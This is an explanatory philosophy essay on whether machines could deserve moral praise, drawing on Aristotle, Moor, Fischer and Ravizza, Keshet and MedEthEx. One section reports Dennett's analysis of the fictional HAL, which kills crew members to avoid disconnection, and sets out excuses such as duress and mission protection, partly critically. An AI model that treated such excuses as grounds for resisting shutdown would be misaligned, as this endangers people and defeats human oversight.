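# When a machine could deserve moral praise: the proposed conditions and the Moral Turing Test

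## What it means to praise an agent, and how the question reached machines

To praise someone morally is to give them credit for something they did. Moral praise differs from pleasure at a good result and from admiration for a skill because the person giving it believes the person receiving it deserves it. Philosophers since Aristotle have disagreed about what makes a person deserve praise. Since the 1970s, some philosophers have also asked whether a machine could deserve it and what that would require.

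In a hypothetical case, a hospital uses an automatic system to release drugs to the wards and record every dose. The system finds that it recorded 5 milligrams of a painkiller for a patient who received 10. It reports the mistake to the ward at once, although the hospital scores the system on its errors and the report lowers its score. A human pharmacist at the same hospital finds the same kind of mistake in one of her own entries and also reports it at once, although her record suffers for it. Most people would give the pharmacist at least some credit. It is much less clear that the system has earned any, even though it did the same thing.

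### Four judgements about one report

Someone who looks at the pharmacist's report can pass four judgements on it, and everyday talk runs them together.

One concerns the outcome. Because the pharmacist spoke up, a nurse held back the next dose and the patient came to no harm. This outcome depended partly on luck. If the nurse had given the next dose sooner, the outcome would have been bad even though the pharmacist had behaved no differently.

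Another is that the act itself, reporting the error, was right. People do the right thing for many reasons, and a pharmacist who admits an error only because auditors are coming in the morning has still done the right thing.

The hospital can also use her record to judge her reliability, meaning how likely she is to report the next mistake too. But reliability alone is not enough for praise, since nobody thinks a smoke alarm deserves praise for never having missed a fire.

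Whether she deserves credit is a separate question, and the answer depends on why she made this report and whether the decision was really hers. Philosophers call the credit an action earns from the reason behind it "moral worth". A less reliable person can even deserve more credit than a reliable one. A pharmacist who hid her last two mistakes and now confesses to the third can't be counted on to report the next, but she may deserve more credit for confessing than a colleague who does so routinely.

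The dispensing system can act as rightly as the pharmacist and get the same outcome, and it may well be more reliable than she is, but none of this settles whether it deserves credit.

Not everyone accepts that credit needs a separate judgement. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm (2015), in *Issues in robot ethics seen through the lens of a moral Turing test*, observe that a classical utilitarian, who assesses conduct by its consequences alone, can take "acting good" as an indication of "being good". They contrast this view with those of Aristotle, who separated the two, and Kant, who tied moral action to a will that acts from duty. They also ask why we should demand more of a robot than of people, when we have only behaviour to go on in judging one another's characters. This is a fair point about evidence, but it does not show that the behaviour is what we praise. The pharmacist who feared the auditors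 and the pharmacist who worried about the patient may act identically, yet anyone who learned of the difference would give less credit to the one who feared the auditors.

The word "responsible" also has several senses. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished them, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* applies his scheme to computers. Causal responsibility means only that something brought an event about, and the dispensing system clearly has that. Role responsibility covers the duties that come with a job. Liability responsibility concerns who is legally at fault and must pay, which in a hospital will be some person or company. Capacity responsibility is the ability to understand what the relevant norms require, to reason about what to do in light of them, and to control one's conduct accordingly. The dispute about praising machines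 is mostly about this capacity.

### Agents, moral agents and two kinds of autonomy

Hew (2015), in *Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies*, broadly defines an agent as something that can act in the world. Engineers define an intelligent agent about as broadly, as anything that closes a loop from sensors to effectors (the parts that act on the world) without human intervention. As Hew points out, mousetraps, thermostats, cruise controls and the valves that refill toilet tanks all qualify, and so does the dispensing system. A moral agent is an agent that can deserve moral praise or blame for what it does, and Hew takes it as uncontroversial that a mousetrap is not one.

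A moral patient is a being that someone can wrong. Gunkel describes moral agents as responsible for actions and moral patients as on the receiving end of them. A newborn baby is a moral patient, although it cannot yet deserve blame for anything. Asking whether a hospital could wrong its dispensing system by scrapping it is therefore different from asking whether the system deserves praise for its report.

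Most accounts of human responsibility share three conditions, according to a later Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry of the same title (2012). The person must have a causal connection to the outcome, know about and be able to consider the possible consequences, and be free to choose how to act. The pharmacist meets all three. The dispensing system meets the causal condition, but philosophers disagree about whether it meets the other two, especially freedom.

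Engineers describe many machines as autonomous, but they don't mean that the machines have the freedom that moral praise requires. According to the 2012 entry, autonomy in computer science usually refers to a system's ability to carry out complex tasks in unpredictable surroundings, for long periods, without human involvement. In moral philosophy, an autonomous person acts on thoughts and motives that are authentically her own and can control her behaviour. Either kind of autonomy can exist without the other. If hospital rules required a second signature on everything the pharmacist dispenses, she would not be autonomous in the engineering sense, but her honesty about the mistake would still be her own. The dispensing system may run for months without anyone touching it and have no motives of its own.

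Writers on robots often require more independence than freedom from supervision. In *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, Sullins (2006) first requires that a robot be significantly autonomous from both its programmers and its operators. Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, doubt that any engineered thing could meet this requirement. They argue that a robot might have every capacity usually expected of a moral agent and still lack autonomy, because having been engineered would undermine it. If they are right, improving the dispensing system's abilities would not make it autonomous, since the problem is how it acquired them.

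Arguments of this kind state necessary conditions. A necessary condition is one a thing must meet to qualify, while a sufficient condition is one that guarantees it qualifies. A machine that fails one necessary condition does not deserve praise, whatever else it can do, but a machine that meets several may still fail another that nobody has thought of. Hew says explicitly that he offers only a necessary condition, which is that an agent's rules and the mechanisms that supply them must not all trace back to humans outside it. He does not look for sufficient conditions, remarking that the search for them is perhaps the central question of moral philosophy. His argument therefore cannot show that any machine deserves praise.

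### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

The most widely used classification comes from James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, who set it out for general readers in 2009. *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* begins with ethical impact agents, whose actions have ethical consequences whether or not anyone intended them. A digital watch counts if it helps its owner get to appointments on time. So do the robotic jockeys that ride racing camels in Qatar, because they reduce the exploitation of children as riders. The impact can also be bad, or change between good and bad. Moor imagines a program that stores years as two digits, which worked properly until 2000 and caused harm after that.

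Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations built into their design, usually for safety or security. Moor's examples are a cash machine that must pay out the right amount and a cockpit device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. He describes them as having a kind of built-in virtue, which comes from hardware or programming rather than from habit, as it would in a person.

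An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations, work out what to do, and reasonably resolve conflicts between principles. Moor thought in 2009 that sophisticated machines of this kind existed only in science fiction. A full ethical agent also makes ethical judgements across many situations, and has the consciousness, free will and intentionality that people normally ascribe to one another. Intentionality is the property beliefs and desires have of being about something. The standard example of a full ethical agent is a normal adult human.

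The pharmacist, then, is a full ethical agent. The dispensing system is an ethical impact agent on any design, but whether it is more than that depends on how its makers built it, which the story leaves open. If its engineers gave it a routine that compares each entry with the quantity that left the cabinet and sends an alert when the two differ, it is an implicit ethical agent, like the cash machine. It might instead run on a language model, a neural network trained on text that produces text and sometimes actions. If that system processes the danger to the patient, the hospital's disclosure rules and the drop in its own score before it sends the report, and can do the same for problems other than wrong doses, it is a much harder case and a candidate for an explicit ethical agent.

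Moor claims that explicit ethical agents act from ethics, not merely according to it. That sounds like a description of someone who deserves credit, but Gerdes and Øhrstrøm, who adopt Moor's four kinds of ethical agent, write that these agents act because their programming causes them to, not because they want to.

Moor's own defence is an analogy with chess. A chess program plays well without consciousness or free will because it receives adequate information about the game and processes it properly, and Moor suggests that ethics could work the same way. This has some force as an argument about competence, but a chess program can win a tournament without deserving praise, and Moor does not extend the analogy that far. He asks how anyone would praise or punish a robot for its programming, and replies that people can hold a robot that is not a full ethical agent causally responsible, and repair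 or reprogram it if it malfunctions, as a hospital does with its equipment. On Moor's scheme, the explicit version of the dispensing system could be trustworthy, and even good at ethics, without deserving praise.

### From blame to praise

In 1974 the philosopher Laszlo Versenyi published "Can Robots Be Moral?" in the journal *Ethics*. In a passage on its last page, quoted by Gerdes and Øhrstrøm, he defends the attempt to build moral robots against the charge that it is inhuman. He argues that human beings live by setting themselves greater obstacles. They first cultivated the land, then devised tools and machines, and also cultivated members of their own species. Robots belong to the same history, and moral robots are "merely a part that still lies in the future". Versenyi does not list in this passage what a robot would need to earn praise. But given his comparison with cultivating people,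 anyone who later holds a machine's upbringing against it will have to explain why a human upbringing is different.

The next discussions were about blame. Computer errors had begun to hurt people, and the best-known case resembles the invented one. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, gave six patients massive overdoses over two years in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Investigators found software errors, poor testing, bad interface design and overconfidence, and could hardly blame any single person.

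Two 1985 papers in the journal *Metaphilosophy*, summarised in the earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, asked whether the computer itself could bear some of the responsibility. William Bechtel argued that it could. He adapted Daniel Dennett's idea of an intentional system, something whose behaviour people can predict by treating it as a rational creature with beliefs and desires. Bechtel thought that if a computer can have intentional states in roughly this sense, it can be responsible for decisions based on those states, though humans are still responsible for preparing it to take that responsibility.

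John Snapper considered computers that make errors even when they work properly. He granted that they are capable of deliberate choice, despite the programmer's control over the program, but argued that they lack the right mental attitude to their choices, such as regret. Following Aristotle, he concluded that their decisions are not voluntary and that they are not morally responsible for them. In the hospital example, the pharmacist presumably regrets her mistake, and people think well of her for reporting it partly because of that regret. The dispensing system corrects its entry, but nothing in the example suggests that it feels regret.

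In 1989, John Ladd dismissed the idea of attributing moral responsibility to computers as "anthropomorphic nonsense". Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn argued in 1992 that computers lack the intentionality that responsibility requires. Dennett in effect replied in a 1997 essay that considered whether insanity, brainwashing or duress might excuse HAL, the murderous computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. According to the encyclopedia entry, looking for such excuses makes sense only for something that could have been responsible, which is why nobody does it for a thermostat.

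In 2000 Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed in "Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent" that the ultimate objective "should be to build a morally praiseworthy agent" (quoted in Hew). When someone has been hurt, the question of who deserves blame gets mixed up with the question of who should pay, and a machine has no money. Asking about praise avoids this problem, because nobody needs compensation for an honest report.

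In *Ethical and legal aspects of unmanned systems*, Allen (2010) recalled that an article with Varner, apparently this one, began with a different, technical question, which was whether a machine could compute ethical theories such as Kant's or Bentham's. Allen was a philosopher of science and mind who had worked mostly on animal cognition and had studied some computer science, and he brought in Varner because Varner was an ethicist. Even if a machine could correctly compute which acts are right under Kant's theory, it would take a further argument to show that the machine deserved credit for doing them.

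Gerdes and Øhrstrøm raise a related worry about the 2000 paper, asking whether a morally praiseworthy agent is the same as a morally perfect one. The hospital case suggests that the two differ, because perfection is a matter of reliability and the pharmacist earned her credit on an evening when she had made a mistake.

Authors do not agree on what praiseworthiness or moral agency requires. Sullins holds that a robot need not be a person to be a moral agent. DeBaets (2014), in *Can a Robot Pursue the Good?*, asks for a physical body, adaptive learning, empathy in action and an orientation toward the good. A rival proposal, the Moral Turing Test, sets inner requirements aside and passes a machine if judges cannot tell its moral conduct or reasoning from a human's. The conditions that need examining one at a time are these:

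- The agent acts voluntarily, so that the action has its origin in the agent and the agent knows the circumstances.
- It draws its decisions from experience.
- It learns, in the sense that experience changes the rules it acts on.
- Its rules, and whatever supplies them, do not come entirely from outsiders.
- It acts for the right reasons.
- It is conscious.

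## Voluntary action

Aristotle observes in *Nicomachean Ethics* that people praise and blame voluntary actions, but pardon and sometimes pity involuntary ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's current entry on computing also ties moral responsibility to voluntary actions whose outcomes make praise or blame appropriate. If the dispensing system did not send its report voluntarily, it deserves no credit for sending it, however much good the report did.

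### Aristotle's two excuses

Aristotle works out which acts are voluntary by considering two excuses, compulsion and ignorance. An act is compulsory when its origin lies outside the person and the person contributes nothing, as when the wind or captors carry someone off. Ignorance excuses when it concerns the particular circumstances, such as what one is doing, to whom, with what instrument or to what end. Aristotle's examples include a man who lets off a catapult when he only meant to show how it worked, and someone who gives a person a drink to save him but kills him instead. A voluntary act is therefore one that originates in an agent who knows the particular circumstances.

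Both excuses can cancel credit as well as blame. If a colleague uses the pharmacist's password to send the report in her name, the pharmacist has done nothing. If she presses "send" thinking she is saving a draft, she has reported the error by accident. The ward learns of the error in both cases, but she deserves no credit for it.

Aristotle does not accept every kind of ignorance as an excuse. He thinks a person who doesn't know what she ought to do is bad, and that ignorance doesn't excuse anyone who is responsible for it. He mentions laws that doubled the penalty for offences committed while drunk because the offender could have avoided getting drunk.

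Some acts are mixed, with both voluntary and involuntary features. A ship's crew throws the cargo overboard in a storm, which nobody would choose in the abstract but any sensible person would do to save the ship. A man does something shameful because a tyrant who holds his family orders him to. Aristotle thinks such acts are closer to voluntary ones, because the person moves his own limbs and the act is worth choosing at that moment. People even earn praise for them when they endure something painful for a great and noble end. The pharmacist's report is a mild case, since she would rather keep a clean record but accepts the damage for the patient's sake.

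Aristotle denies that attractive goals compel people to act. If they did, he argues, every act would be compulsory, because people do everything for the sake of something pleasant or noble. By the same reasoning, a machine's act is not compulsory just because a goal reliably moves the machine to do it. Whether it matters that engineers put the goal there is a separate question about where an agent's rules come from.

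The standard so far is low, since Aristotle says that children and animals act voluntarily. He reserves "choice" for something narrower, the "deliberate desire of things in our own power". Deliberating means starting from an end and working back through the means to a step one can take now. A doctor, for example, takes the goal of healing as given and deliberates about how to achieve it.

The standard may even be too low. Anton (2016), in *Sculpting Character*, argues that an inner origin and knowledge are not enough for voluntary action on Aristotle's own account. Ageing, for instance, begins inside a person and she knows about it, yet she does not age voluntarily. Anton adds a third requirement from Aristotle, that the act be "up to us", which means that appetite and reason both help cause it and that the agent could in theory have acted differently.

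On this account, the dispensing system is a better candidate for voluntary action than it first appears. Its report begins with a comparison inside the system, without anyone outside pressing a button, and it has a record of the drug, the dose and the patient. People can still dispute whether having a record amounts to knowing, and whether anything in the system counts as appetite.

### Does a voluntary act require regret?

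Snapper (1985) granted that computers can choose deliberately, but argued that they do not act voluntarily because they lack attitudes such as regret. This does not follow from Aristotle's account of the voluntary. When Aristotle defines the voluntary, he brings in regret only for acts that people do because of ignorance. Someone who unknowingly harms another person has acted involuntarily if he is pained by it afterwards, and "not voluntarily" if he isn't. Someone who knows the circumstances and acts from an origin within himself acts voluntarily whether he regrets it or not, since otherwise a thief who felt no regret could never steal voluntarily.

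Granting that the computer chooses while denying that it acts voluntarily also raises a difficulty, because Aristotle holds that every choice is voluntary, although not everything voluntary is a choice. If the computer really chooses in his sense, it also acts voluntarily.

In *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (1997, republished 2020), Dennett points out that the legal idea of a guilty mind covers purposes, beliefs and negligence but does not require a capacity for remorse. Courts do not excuse a murderer for being cold-blooded. Law and morality can differ, but most people would also find it odd to excuse such a murderer morally.

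Snapper's argument can be repaired by using Aristotle's definition of choice as deliberate *desire*. A computer might deliberate without desiring. The dispensing system can work back from "the ward must know the true dose" to "send this message now" without wanting the ward to know anything. Regret would then be evidence of desire, because a person who wants an outcome is usually pained when she has prevented it. But the repaired argument implies that the computer does not choose at all, whereas Snapper had granted that it does. It also doesn't rule out that a machine could want something and show it in other ways, for example by trying another route when the first message fails.

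According to a note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Snapper proposed holding computers liable in civil law through something like malpractice insurance, so that injured people would receive compensation and rising premiums would push the people paying them to improve the systems. *Responsibility for computer-based decisions in health care* (Snapper, 2009) develops a related model for medicine, in which a computer can count as responsible for certain kinds of errors. Snapper defends this model by arguing that wider use of such machines would benefit society. A hospital could adopt it for its dispensing system without deciding whether the system had ever acted voluntarily.

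### If the program fixes what the machine does

A more familiar objection is that computers lack freedom. Stahl writes in *Responsible computers?* (2006) that hardware and software determine what a computer does, so it has neither free will nor freedom of action. He adds that this is true even when people no longer understand the computer well enough to predict what it will do.

Stahl presents this as part of the standard case against computers being responsible, but his own view does not depend on it. He notes that philosophers have not settled whether humans are free either. He would avoid the dispute by assigning computers "quasi-responsibility" wherever treating them as responsible serves the same social purposes as holding people responsible. That may be sensible policy, but it leaves open whether a machine deserves credit.

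The objection assumes that nothing acts freely if earlier conditions fix what it does, and this applies to people too. If the state of the pharmacist's brain and the laws of nature together fixed her decision to report, then by this assumption she was not free and deserves no more credit than the system. Someone who uses the assumption against machines alone must hold that human decisions are not fixed in advance. They must also explain why this openness supports freedom better than chance does, since an engineer can easily connect a machine to a source of chance.

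Compatibilists hold that an action can be free even if earlier causes determined it, because freedom depends on the kind of control that produced the action. The pharmacist might send her report after thinking about the patient, or her hand might hit the key during a seizure. Earlier causes may have determined both events, but she controls only the first.

### Reasons-responsiveness

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza explain this control in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They distinguish the power to do otherwise from what they call guidance control, and they think responsibility requires only guidance control. Suppose a supervisor has already seen the pharmacist's error and will send the report in her name if she stays silent. The pharmacist doesn't know this and sends it herself. The report would have gone out in her name whatever she did, but she still guided her own conduct,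 and she seems to deserve the same credit as she would without the supervisor. Fischer and Ravizza therefore disagree with any reading of "up to us" that requires a real alternative.

To find out whether someone had guidance control, one identifies the process that led to the action, such as ordinary deliberation or a hypnotist's suggestion, and imagines the same process operating when the reasons for acting are different. The process must be *receptive*, meaning that it lets the agent recognise reasons, including some moral ones, in a regular pattern that other people can understand. It must also be *reactive*, meaning that the agent can act on the reasons it recognises.

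Fischer and Ravizza require much less reactivity than receptivity. The agent need only act differently in one possible case where the same process operates and there is sufficient reason to act differently, and must do so for that reason. They keep this requirement weak because people often fail to do what they see they should, and we still hold them responsible.

Their last requirement is that the process be the agent's own. A person makes it her own by coming to see herself, based on appropriate evidence, as the source of her actions and a fair target for praise and blame. This requirement concerns the agent's history, while receptivity and reactivity concern how the process works now.

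For the dispensing system, the test is what would happen if the situation were different:

| Change in the situation | What a reasons-responsive system should do |
|---|---|
| The patient received 5 milligrams, exactly as recorded | Send no correction |
| The patient received 100 milligrams | Use the fastest route to someone who can treat the patient |
| A nurse has already found and corrected the error | Log the correction without raising an urgent alarm |
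| The usual recipient has gone off duty | Find someone else who can act on the report |
| The hospital doubles the penalty for recorded errors | Report exactly as before |
| Nobody will check whether the system reported | Report exactly as before |

The last two rows matter as much as the others. A system that reports less when the penalty rises is responding to something that has no bearing on whether the ward needs to know. A system can also pass these two rows too easily. The penalty won't affect the version with a fixed routine, which sends an alert whenever the entry and the quantity differ, because that version has no information about penalties. But it will also send its alert to the person who has gone off duty. Like a smoke alarm, it tracks only one fact that gives a reason.

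A version that runs on a language model might give the right response in every row. This would be evidence of receptivity and reactivity, but not proof, since engineers could also store those responses in a list. A better test would use changes that nobody had prepared for, such as a patient asking the staff not to discuss her medication in front of her family. The system should still report the dose, but privately.

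In *Artificial Moral Agency*, Gudmunsen (2023) agrees that an artificial system could in principle respond to moral reasons. But he argues that such systems would usually still not be responsible, because they rely on others for their moral judgements or because somebody designed them. His objection concerns the ownership requirement, and even complete success with the table would not answer it.

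### HAL and its excuses

Dennett applies similar ideas to HAL, which runs the spaceship in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. After HAL appears to malfunction, the astronauts Dave and Frank discuss disconnecting it. HAL kills Frank and three hibernating crew members, and Dave then disconnects it.

Dennett begins with credit instead of blame. In 1996 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in the first game of their match. Dennett argues that Deep Blue deserves the credit for the win, because its designers did not find the winning moves, and one designer would never have dared to consider one of the captures it made. Kasparov's teachers do not get the credit for his victories either. This is a good argument that the credit for an agent's achievements does not pass to whoever trained it. But Deep Blue's credit is for playing chess rather than for moral conduct. As Dennett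 says, it cannot even consider cheating, and nothing else it could do at the board would be a misdeed.

Dennett argues that to be morally responsible, a machine also needs knowledge of the human world and what he calls higher-order intentionality, which is the ability to have beliefs about its own beliefs and desires about its own desires. Deep Blue shows little sign of higher-order intentionality. HAL, by contrast, notices that a situation is new to it, complains that it cannot put a suspicion out of its mind, and declares enthusiasm for the mission, which may or may not be sincere. Dennett thinks a being that can make such a declaration sincerely must also be able to make it insincerely.

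He then goes through the excuses that a court might consider for a human defendant:

- **Insanity.** If HAL has states that work much as emotions do, a blown fuse or the stress of the mission could have unbalanced them. Dennett thinks that would justify a verdict of diminished responsibility.
- **Brainwashing.** HAL's makers trained it for its mission. Dennett says training becomes brainwashing when the agent can no longer think for itself, meaning that new evidence and argument can no longer move it. The only evidence of this in HAL is that it made a mistake, although computers of its series were supposed to be incapable of error. Dennett calls that supposed infallibility the weakest point in the story, because a computer that takes risky short cuts in its searches, as HAL does, is always open to error.
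- **Duress.** HAL faced disconnection and may have killed to defend itself.
- **Ignorance.** HAL may not have understood that disconnection was reversible. Dennett suggests that this ignorance might be excusable and that the blame might belong to its trainers for not telling it.

Aristotle would excuse this kind of ignorance, since it concerns what Dave was about to do. Duress is harder to accept as an excuse, because Aristotle treats most acts under threat as voluntary and says that a person should face death rather than do certain things. Killing three sleeping people is also hard to see as defence against an attacker. Dennett also suggests on HAL's behalf that it may have believed its disconnection would endanger the whole mission, which would put it in the same dilemma as a human officer with that belief.

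These excuses at least make sense for HAL, which matters more here than whether they succeed. They also suggest how a machine could fail to earn credit for a particular act. If a power surge makes the dispensing system send its report, the system deserves no credit for it, even if it would on other days. Dennett's case is still conditional, because HAL is fictional and its author could give it whatever inner life the plot needed.

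### Does a language model choose?

Chance plays a part in what a language model writes, which raises the question of choice in a new way. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The program running the model divides the scores by a setting called temperature, converts the results into probabilities, and draws one token at random according to them. A lower temperature makes the draw favour high-scoring tokens more strongly. The program then adds the token to the text and repeats the process.

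Suppose that the dispensing system runs on such a model and must answer with one of two words, "report" or "wait". With only two options, the probability of the one with the higher score is

1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

where d is the difference between the scores, T is the temperature and e is about 2.718. Let "report" score higher by 1. At a temperature of 1, e^(−1) is about 0.37, so the probability of "report" is 1/1.37, or 0.73, and the probability of "wait" is 0.27. At a temperature of 0.5 the same difference counts double. Now e^(−2) is about 0.14, and the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12.

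In a hundred identical cases, the system would report about 73 times at the first temperature setting and 88 times at the second, lower one. The technician who lowered the temperature gave the system no new reason to report. The random number that selects "report" carries no information about the patient, so the system has not overcome a temptation to wait, and this kind of chance cannot give it control.

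Randomness does not take control away either, provided that the scores follow the reasons. Suppose that a tenfold overdose puts the score for "report" 5 above the score for "wait". At a temperature of 1, the probability of reporting is then above 0.99. If the entry was correct and the score for "wait" is 5 higher, the probability of reporting is below 0.01. The system's action therefore still depends almost entirely on the facts. Enough noise would break this connection, and at a temperature of 100 even the overdose would give a probability of only 0.51. Always taking the highest score would remove the noise and make the system more consistent, but it would not make its decisions any more its own.

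Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, reaches the same conclusion about chance, that "randomness introduces indeterminacy, not authorship". He also denies that language models have any kind of agency that could make them responsible. He starts from the premise that responsibility requires commitment. A person who deliberately deceives someone has committed herself to a course of action and can answer for it, while a person who causes harm during an epileptic seizure has made no such commitment.

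Keshet argues that to make a commitment, an agent must have *intrinsic* intentionality, which means its thoughts are about something for the agent itself and not only for people who interpret it. The agent must also be able to regard its actions as its own. A thermometer that shows 22°C in a colder room is malfunctioning, but it is not mistaken, because the reading means something only to the people who use it. Keshet thinks language models are like the thermometer in this respect, and that they also have no unified point of view from which to endorse or disown what they produce. He concludes that they meet neither requirement and so are not responsible.

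Keshet extends the argument to models that write out intermediate steps or compare several candidate answers before they reply. Such a system usually selects an answer because it is likely, agrees with other answers or scores well on an external measure. He denies that this amounts to recognising one consideration as a better reason than another, although from outside the process looks like Aristotle's deliberation.

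A compatibilist can accept everything Keshet says about sampling. Keshet holds that freedom consists in ownership and responsiveness to reasons, not in unpredictability, and he says that his account fits with compatibilism. His case therefore depends on the claim that statistical correlations govern a language model's behaviour *instead of* reasons-responsive control. The compatibilist answers that both can govern behaviour at once. Electrical and chemical processes govern the pharmacist's neurons, and nobody infers from this that she ignores reasons. Describing the mechanism, whether as cells or as probabilities, does not settle whether the conduct would change if the reasons did, which can only be found out by changing the reasons and observing the conduct.

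Keshet's account of training does not settle the question either. He says that models learn to predict the next token in human text and that sampling plays no part in training, which is true of the first stage. But developers commonly go on to use reinforcement learning, in which a model samples its own answers and is trained to make the high-scoring ones more likely. This does not show that the resulting model responds to reasons, but it does mean that the model has been shaped by more than predicting human text.

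Some of the evidence Keshet mentions does bear on responsiveness. Keshet cites Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), who found amplified cognitive biases in the moral decisions of language models. A bias changes a decision even though the reasons stay the same, so a strong enough bias would count against regular receptivity. Keshet also says that a model may insist on keeping promises in one conversation and justify breaking them in another, with no capacity to reconcile the two. A model that did this whatever the circumstances would fail Fischer and Ravizza's test, but one that defended breaking a promise only when someone's life depended on it would pass that part of the test. People are inconsistent and biased too, so the result depends on how regular a model's pattern is and may differ from one model to another.

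Keshet's argument is hardest to answer on ownership, because Fischer and Ravizza also require it. A compatibilist might look for ownership in how the dispensing system behaves after the report. If a nurse challenges the figures, the system might defend them, or withdraw them when she produces better evidence and correct its later entries. Keshet would say that people can interpret this behaviour as commitment, but that the system has not committed itself to anything. Gudmunsen, however, holds that a system has beliefs and intentions when it has states that function in the right way, and that many artificial systems already have such states. The two disagree about what intentionality is, which does not depend on how a model samples its words.

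## Deciding from experience and changing by learning

An agent must know the circumstances to act voluntarily, and it learns them from experience. The pharmacist knows that her patient received 10 milligrams because she counted what was left in the cabinet. Experience has also shaped how she decides. Suppose early in her career she watched a colleague keep quiet about a mistake until a patient collapsed, and she has reported her own mistakes immediately ever since.

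Experience figures in two possible conditions for praise. The *experience condition* requires that past experience enter a single decision as information about the world. The *learning condition* requires that experience change how the agent makes later decisions. A system can meet one without the other. For example, the version of the dispensing system with a fixed routine uses the count from the cabinet in each decision, but even a thousand errors would not change the routine.

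### Bechtel on states that are about the world

For the count to enter the decision as information, something inside the system has to be about the cabinet. Keshet compared machines to a thermometer to argue that a machine's states are about things only for the people who use it. William Bechtel had argued in 1985 that a computer's states could be about things for the computer itself.

Bechtel started from Dennett's idea of an intentional system, a system whose behaviour people can predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it. This alone is a low standard, since people can predict a thermostat by supposing that it wants the room at 20 degrees and believes the room is colder. Bechtel modified the idea to support a stronger claim, that a computer's internal states can come to be about the world.

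This would make a decision the computer's own, just as a person's decision is her own when it comes from her beliefs and aims. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of Bechtel, the computer's makers remain responsible for building it and putting it to work, which was a separate decision.

In the dispensing system, a stored figure of 10 milligrams might be a state of this kind. Unlike a "10" printed on a cardboard box, it changes when the cabinet releases a drug, guides what the system does next, and is corrected when a new count differs from it.

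Friedman and Kahn, who denied that computers could be moral agents, relied on John Searle's Chinese room argument. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese and uses a rule book to match Chinese questions with Chinese answers. People outside the room receive sensible replies, but the man understands none of them, and Searle concluded that running a program does not by itself produce understanding. Bechtel (1996), in *Responsibility and Decision Making in the Era of Neural Networks*, replies that Searle's contrast between people and machines rests on an illusion. Because people can use language to describe what their thoughts are about, the contents of those thoughts seem to them simply given. Bechtel thinks they are using one system of representation to specify the contents of another.

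If he is right, people do not have a special kind of intentionality that machines must lack, but it does not follow that any actual machine has intentionality. Bechtel thought that building neural networks into robots was an important step towards creating it, and he assumed that AI research would eventually produce agents with motives. His argument therefore explains how a machine could become responsible, but it does not show that the dispensing system is responsible.

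In the same paper, Bechtel considers a comparison suggested to him by the philosopher Larry May. We blame people for getting drunk even if they could not have predicted what they would do afterwards, so perhaps we should also blame designers who knowingly build unpredictable agents. Bechtel instead compares designers with parents, because people build AI systems expecting good results, much as parents hope their children will do good. Parents who have done their best are not to blame for what their adult children do, and he thinks the same is true of designers who have taken due precautions.

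This comparison is lenient toward designers, who should take more precautions than parents because they can test a system thousands of times before releasing it and withdraw it later. The comparison works better for credit, since parents can be proud of having raised an honest pharmacist without reducing the credit she deserves for the report. A manufacturer could likewise deserve credit for preparing a machine well, even if the machine also deserved some for what it did.

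### A program that learned a rule of medical ethics

*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes two programs, one that learns and one that doesn't. The one that doesn't, Jeremy, applies Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism. For each person an action affects, the user estimates how pleasant or unpleasant the effect will be, from +2 to −2, and how likely it is. Jeremy converts the likelihood to 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2, multiplies the two numbers, adds up the results for everyone affected, and recommends the action with the highest total. Its formula stays the same however many cases it handles.

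The program that learns, MedEthEx, advises on one kind of dilemma. A competent adult patient has refused a treatment, and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. An expert scores both actions on three duties: preventing harm, doing good (by improving the patient's quality of life) and respecting the patient's autonomy. The scores run from −2, when an action seriously violates a duty, to +2, when it satisfies the duty to the greatest degree. The expert also says which action is right.

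The researchers trained the program on four cases, with scores listed here in the order harm, good, autonomy:

| The patient refuses | Try again | Accept | Right action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A life-saving antibiotic, on long-standing religious grounds | +2, +2, −1 | −2, −2, +2 | Accept |
| A medicine that would only ease symptoms, because of untrue rumours | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | Accept |
| Chemotherapy that would add a few months of life, because he has convinced himself that he has no cancer | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | Try again |
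| Simple surgery for a disfiguring growth, apparently because of depression | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | Try again |

The program works with the differences between the two actions. In the antibiotic case, accepting scores 4 lower than trying again on harm, 4 lower on good and 3 higher on autonomy. Swapping the two actions turns each right answer into a wrong one, so the four cases provide eight examples. MedEthEx then uses inductive logic programming, a technique that searches for general rules that fit all the right examples and none of the wrong ones. It found that an action is preferable to the alternative if at least one of these statements is true:

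- It scores at least 3 higher on autonomy.
- It scores no more than 1 lower on harm, 3 lower on good and 1 lower on autonomy.
- It scores at least 1 higher on harm and no more than 2 lower on autonomy.
- It scores at least 3 higher on good and no more than 2 lower on autonomy.

In words, a health worker should challenge a refusal that isn't fully autonomous if accepting it would even slightly violate the duty to prevent harm or seriously violate the duty to do good.

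In a new case, a patient refuses an injection that would prevent a dangerous blood clot but would not otherwise improve her life. She refuses because of an irrational fear that will probably pass. Trying again scores +2 on harm, 0 on good and −1 on autonomy, while accepting her refusal scores −2, 0 and +1. Trying again is therefore 4 higher on harm, equal on good and 2 lower on autonomy. This satisfies the rule requiring a score at least 1 higher on harm and no more than 2 lower on autonomy, so the program's advice is to try again. If the patient is instead refusing on a principle she has thought through, accepting scores +2 on autonomy. Trying again is then 3 lower on autonomy, which exceeds the rule's limit, so the advice changes to accepting her refusal.

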